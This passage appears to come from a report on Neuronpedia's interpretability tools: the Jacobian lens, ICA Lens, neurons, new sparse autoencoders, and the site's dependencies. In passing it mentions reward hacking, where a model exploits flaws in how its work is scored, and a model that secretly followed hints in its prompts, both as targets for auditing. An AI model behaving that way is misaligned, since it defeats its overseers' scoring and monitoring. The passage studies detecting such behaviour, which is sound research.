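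Suppose activations have two numbers, the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "spiders" and (0, 1) for "banana", and a middle layer has the activation (1, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spiders" a score of 1 and "banana" a score of 3. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J turns the activation into (3, 1), and "spiders" comes first. In Neuronpedia's real example, Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any steps, and the lens ranks "spiders" first partway through the model's layers.

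The lens has far fewer parameters than an SAE and takes much less compute to fit. For a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B, J has 2,304 × 2,304 entries per layer, or about 5.3 million, compared with 75.5 million parameters for the narrowest *Gemma Scope* SAE. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B that used 25 prompts of 128 tokens. The method needs one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the model's width, so the same recipe on Gemma 2 2B would take 57,600 passes over about 7 million tokens, and these would cover every layer at once. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for each of their narrowest SAEs. A backward pass takes more compute than reading a token once, but the gap is still more than a hundredfold.

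Neuronpedia fitted its own lenses with Anthropic's library, according to the description of its *Jacobian Lens* files. The lenses average over 1,000 prompts, which would narrow the gap a lot, though the reviewer notes that 10 prompts did almost as well in Anthropic's tests. By July the site offered lenses for 36 models.

#### What it misses

The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so it can't name "twenty-two" if the model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases, and the reviewer's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as the first line of an unannounced poem. Suppressing these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The team calls this result preliminary, but it suggests that a lens for a model without tokens like these would miss such ideas. An SAE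 isn't limited to the vocabulary, but someone has to label its latents.

The reviewer rates the lens as comparable to SAEs overall, and expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts along with many more unimportant ones. The reviewer considers the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. By the reviewer's summary, the lens was moderately better than SAEs and about as good as NLAs in some settings, but much worse at spotting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

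A reader who commented on the review tested Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen 2.5 7B on a model that secretly followed hints in its prompts. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set beforehand. SAEs did no better against word counts in AxBench, so the lens may share their main weakness on this kind of task.

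#### The failed replication on GPT-2

A LessWrong post, *J-Lens*, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models. It first tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer, on 60 prompts. On GPT-2 Small, the J-lens ranked the token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 Medium, it ranked the token higher at only 1 of 23 layers, where the two were nearly tied at 220 and 221. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, though looking ahead is supposed to be its strength.

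A self-described beginner wrote the post's code with AI help but checked it sensibly. Replacing J with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, as it should. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Excluding more of each text's first tokens from the fit improved results in the early layers up to twentyfold, but the J-lens still lost everywhere.

The same post gives reasons not to generalise. The largest model tested has 355 million parameters, and earlier research had found that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little to correct. Ranking the next token is also not quite the same as finding unspoken intermediate steps, which is what people want the lens for. The successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model dozens of times larger, is more relevant to anyone studying current models. But Neuronpedia also noticed that swapping one concept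 for another easily pushed small models too far.

Several groups have already proposed repairs. *R-lens* targets early layers, where the original lens often returns incoherent tokens, and its advantage grows with model size. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) analyses the lens as an average over the outputs the model is expected to produce, with most of it concentrated on the near future and a few concepts, and uses this analysis to improve the lens. On 15 October 2026 Neuronpedia announced its own revision, the J++ Lens, as a "Better Jacobian Lens". Saved results could be hard to compare when the method changes this quickly, although refitting a lens takes far less compute than retraining an SAE.

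### ICA Lens and plain neurons

In November 2026 Neuronpedia turned to two approaches that are older than SAEs. One is independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical technique for separating mixed signals. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, start from the observation that a meaningful direction is usually quiet and occasionally loud, while a random direction gives values close to a bell curve. They measure the difference with excess kurtosis:

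k = E[z⁴] / E[z²]² − 3

Here z is an activation's position along the direction, minus the average position. A bell curve has k = 0. If the value along a direction is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, k ≈ 95. ICA Lens rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then looks for a set of directions whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible.

This takes no neural network training, but standard ICA can't find more directions than the activation has dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, that means at most 2,304 components, compared with 16,384 latents in the narrowest *Gemma Scope* SAE. If the superposition hypothesis is right, ICA must miss most of the model's features.

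It still did about as well as public SAEs on SAEBench's topic probing. It also did well on Targeted Probe Perturbation when few components were removed, although that is one of the two metrics Chanin advises against. Some components closely resemble an SAE latent. For example, one for stories centred on women has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its nearest latent. Most have only moderate or weak matches. Liu and Han present the two methods as complementary, which is fair, but weak overlap could also mean that one of them is finding unimportant directions.

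The other approach is to go back to plain neurons, using 8.6 million of them from nine models. Neurons come with the model, so they need only dashboards and labels. Their value depends largely on whether Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, which Nanda disputes.

### New SAEs in 2026

People kept training SAEs while these alternatives appeared. Lin and Chanin's June list of 14 new SAEs covers Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. Chanin trained six of them, Karvonen four and Cywinski one. The other three come from Qwen Scope, Alibaba's own release, which is the best evidence of demand outside the usual interpretability community.

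Each of the 14 covers a single layer of its model, usually near the middle, which is enough for searching, steering and looking for unexpected concepts but not for tracing circuits. The cloud company Modal also donated some of the computing. The supply is therefore steady but less extensive than Google's two big releases, and six of the 14 depended on one person who also maintains the library.

Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study by its fellows of SAEs trained on averages over whole conversational turns. Meta researchers have trained transcoders that circuit-tracer now supports. In July Neuronpedia reported a "surge" of contributions to SAELens and thanked four community members by name, but it gave no total to compare with the 58 contributors of December 2025. SAEs seem much more likely to decline gradually into one tool among several than to be abandoned.

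### The exposure of each part

The table assumes the worst case, in which researchers stop using SAEs and their relatives altogether.

| Part | Would survive | Would need rebuilding | Would lose its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Steering with custom directions, attention heads, lenses, NLAs | Search and menus organised around SAEs | SAE benchmark pages, most *Gemma Scope* material |
| Database | Neurons, heads, the format for passages and labels | Dashboards for whatever comes next | Most stored latents, except as a record |
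| Labelling | Methods based on passages | Prompts and scores for values that can be negative | Possibly everything, if new methods produce words directly |
| Inference engine | Reading and changing activations | Very little | Code that runs SAEs |
| SAELens | Collecting, mixing and storing activations | The registry and file formats | SAE types, SAE benchmarks, most of the guides |

Neuronpedia has changed focus before, when Lin dropped its neuron game in 2024. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, posted that year, said the site would be doing well if it could "continuously make itself obsolete". Some pages already list no SAEs. The *Qwen3.6-27B* page, for example, lists HeadVis as its only release, though it still has a box for jumping to an SAE.

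The database depends much more on sparse autoencoders. The 8.6 million new neurons would make up about 6% of it if the rest is the 60 million latents of early 2025 plus the 64 million of *Gemma Scope 2*, or about 15% if the rest is the 50 million latents given on the front page. Most of the rest are latents from sparse dictionaries. These would still matter to anyone checking an older paper, and storing them costs little compared with running models.

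How much labelling would remain depends on what replaces SAEs. Neurons and ICA components need labels as much as latents do, and both can take negative as well as positive values. Neuronpedia has already labelled the two signs separately for OpenAI's sparse model. The J-lens and NLAs produce words themselves, so a shift to those would leave much less to label.

The inference engine depends least on sparse autoencoders. Lin says the site uses it for the Jacobian lens, NLAs, circuit tracing, activations and steering. Of these, only circuit tracing in its present form always needs a sparse dictionary.

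SAELens depends the most on sparse autoencoders, and the new methods haven't given it new uses. Anthropic supplies separate libraries for the J-lens and NLAs, and Liu and Han have their own toolkit. Version 6 can train on any stream of activations, which would help with a new kind of dictionary but not with the J-lens, which needs gradients through the model, or with an NLA, which is a pair of language models. Chanin could perhaps add ICA components to the registry, since each is a direction. But SAELens mainly gives users a registry of existing SAEs and the means to train more.

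The risk is in a way more expensive for Neuronpedia, though, because it has to keep paying for servers while it replaces whatever visitors no longer want.

### Other dependencies

Moving away from SAEs has made Neuronpedia more dependent on one company. Of the six releases from 2026 that need no dictionary, four came from Anthropic or its fellows, and the other two are OpenAI's sparse model and the Drift Calibrator. The ICA and neuron additions in November widen the range a little. If Anthropic stopped publishing its methods, or hosted them itself, Neuronpedia would keep the current versions but lose the source of most of its recent headline releases.

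Every method in this section also needs a model's weights. The J-lens requires more access than an SAE, because fitting it takes gradients as well as activations. If Google and Alibaba, which account for three quarters of the models on the site, stopped releasing weights, changing methods wouldn't help. Switching also wouldn't reduce the reliance on Lin and Chanin, who would have to do the rebuilding.

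AI coding agents could make that rebuilding easier, but they also make it easier for others to do without Decode's code. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that making an interpretability tool is often a matter of "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". The reviewer of Anthropic's paper found that a coding agent reproduced the J-lens pretty well, but recommends checking the result. Luger and colleagues suggest giving Claude the HeadVis repository and having it write the server parts that Anthropic left out. Decode also built interp-engine with AI assistance.

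Lin and colleagues responded with the Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications, because they reasoned that tools that are easy to build are hard to find and keep organised. Computed data and running servers are also harder to replace than code. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an outside interface for exploring the lens, credits Anthropic for its method and code and Neuronpedia for its fitted lenses.
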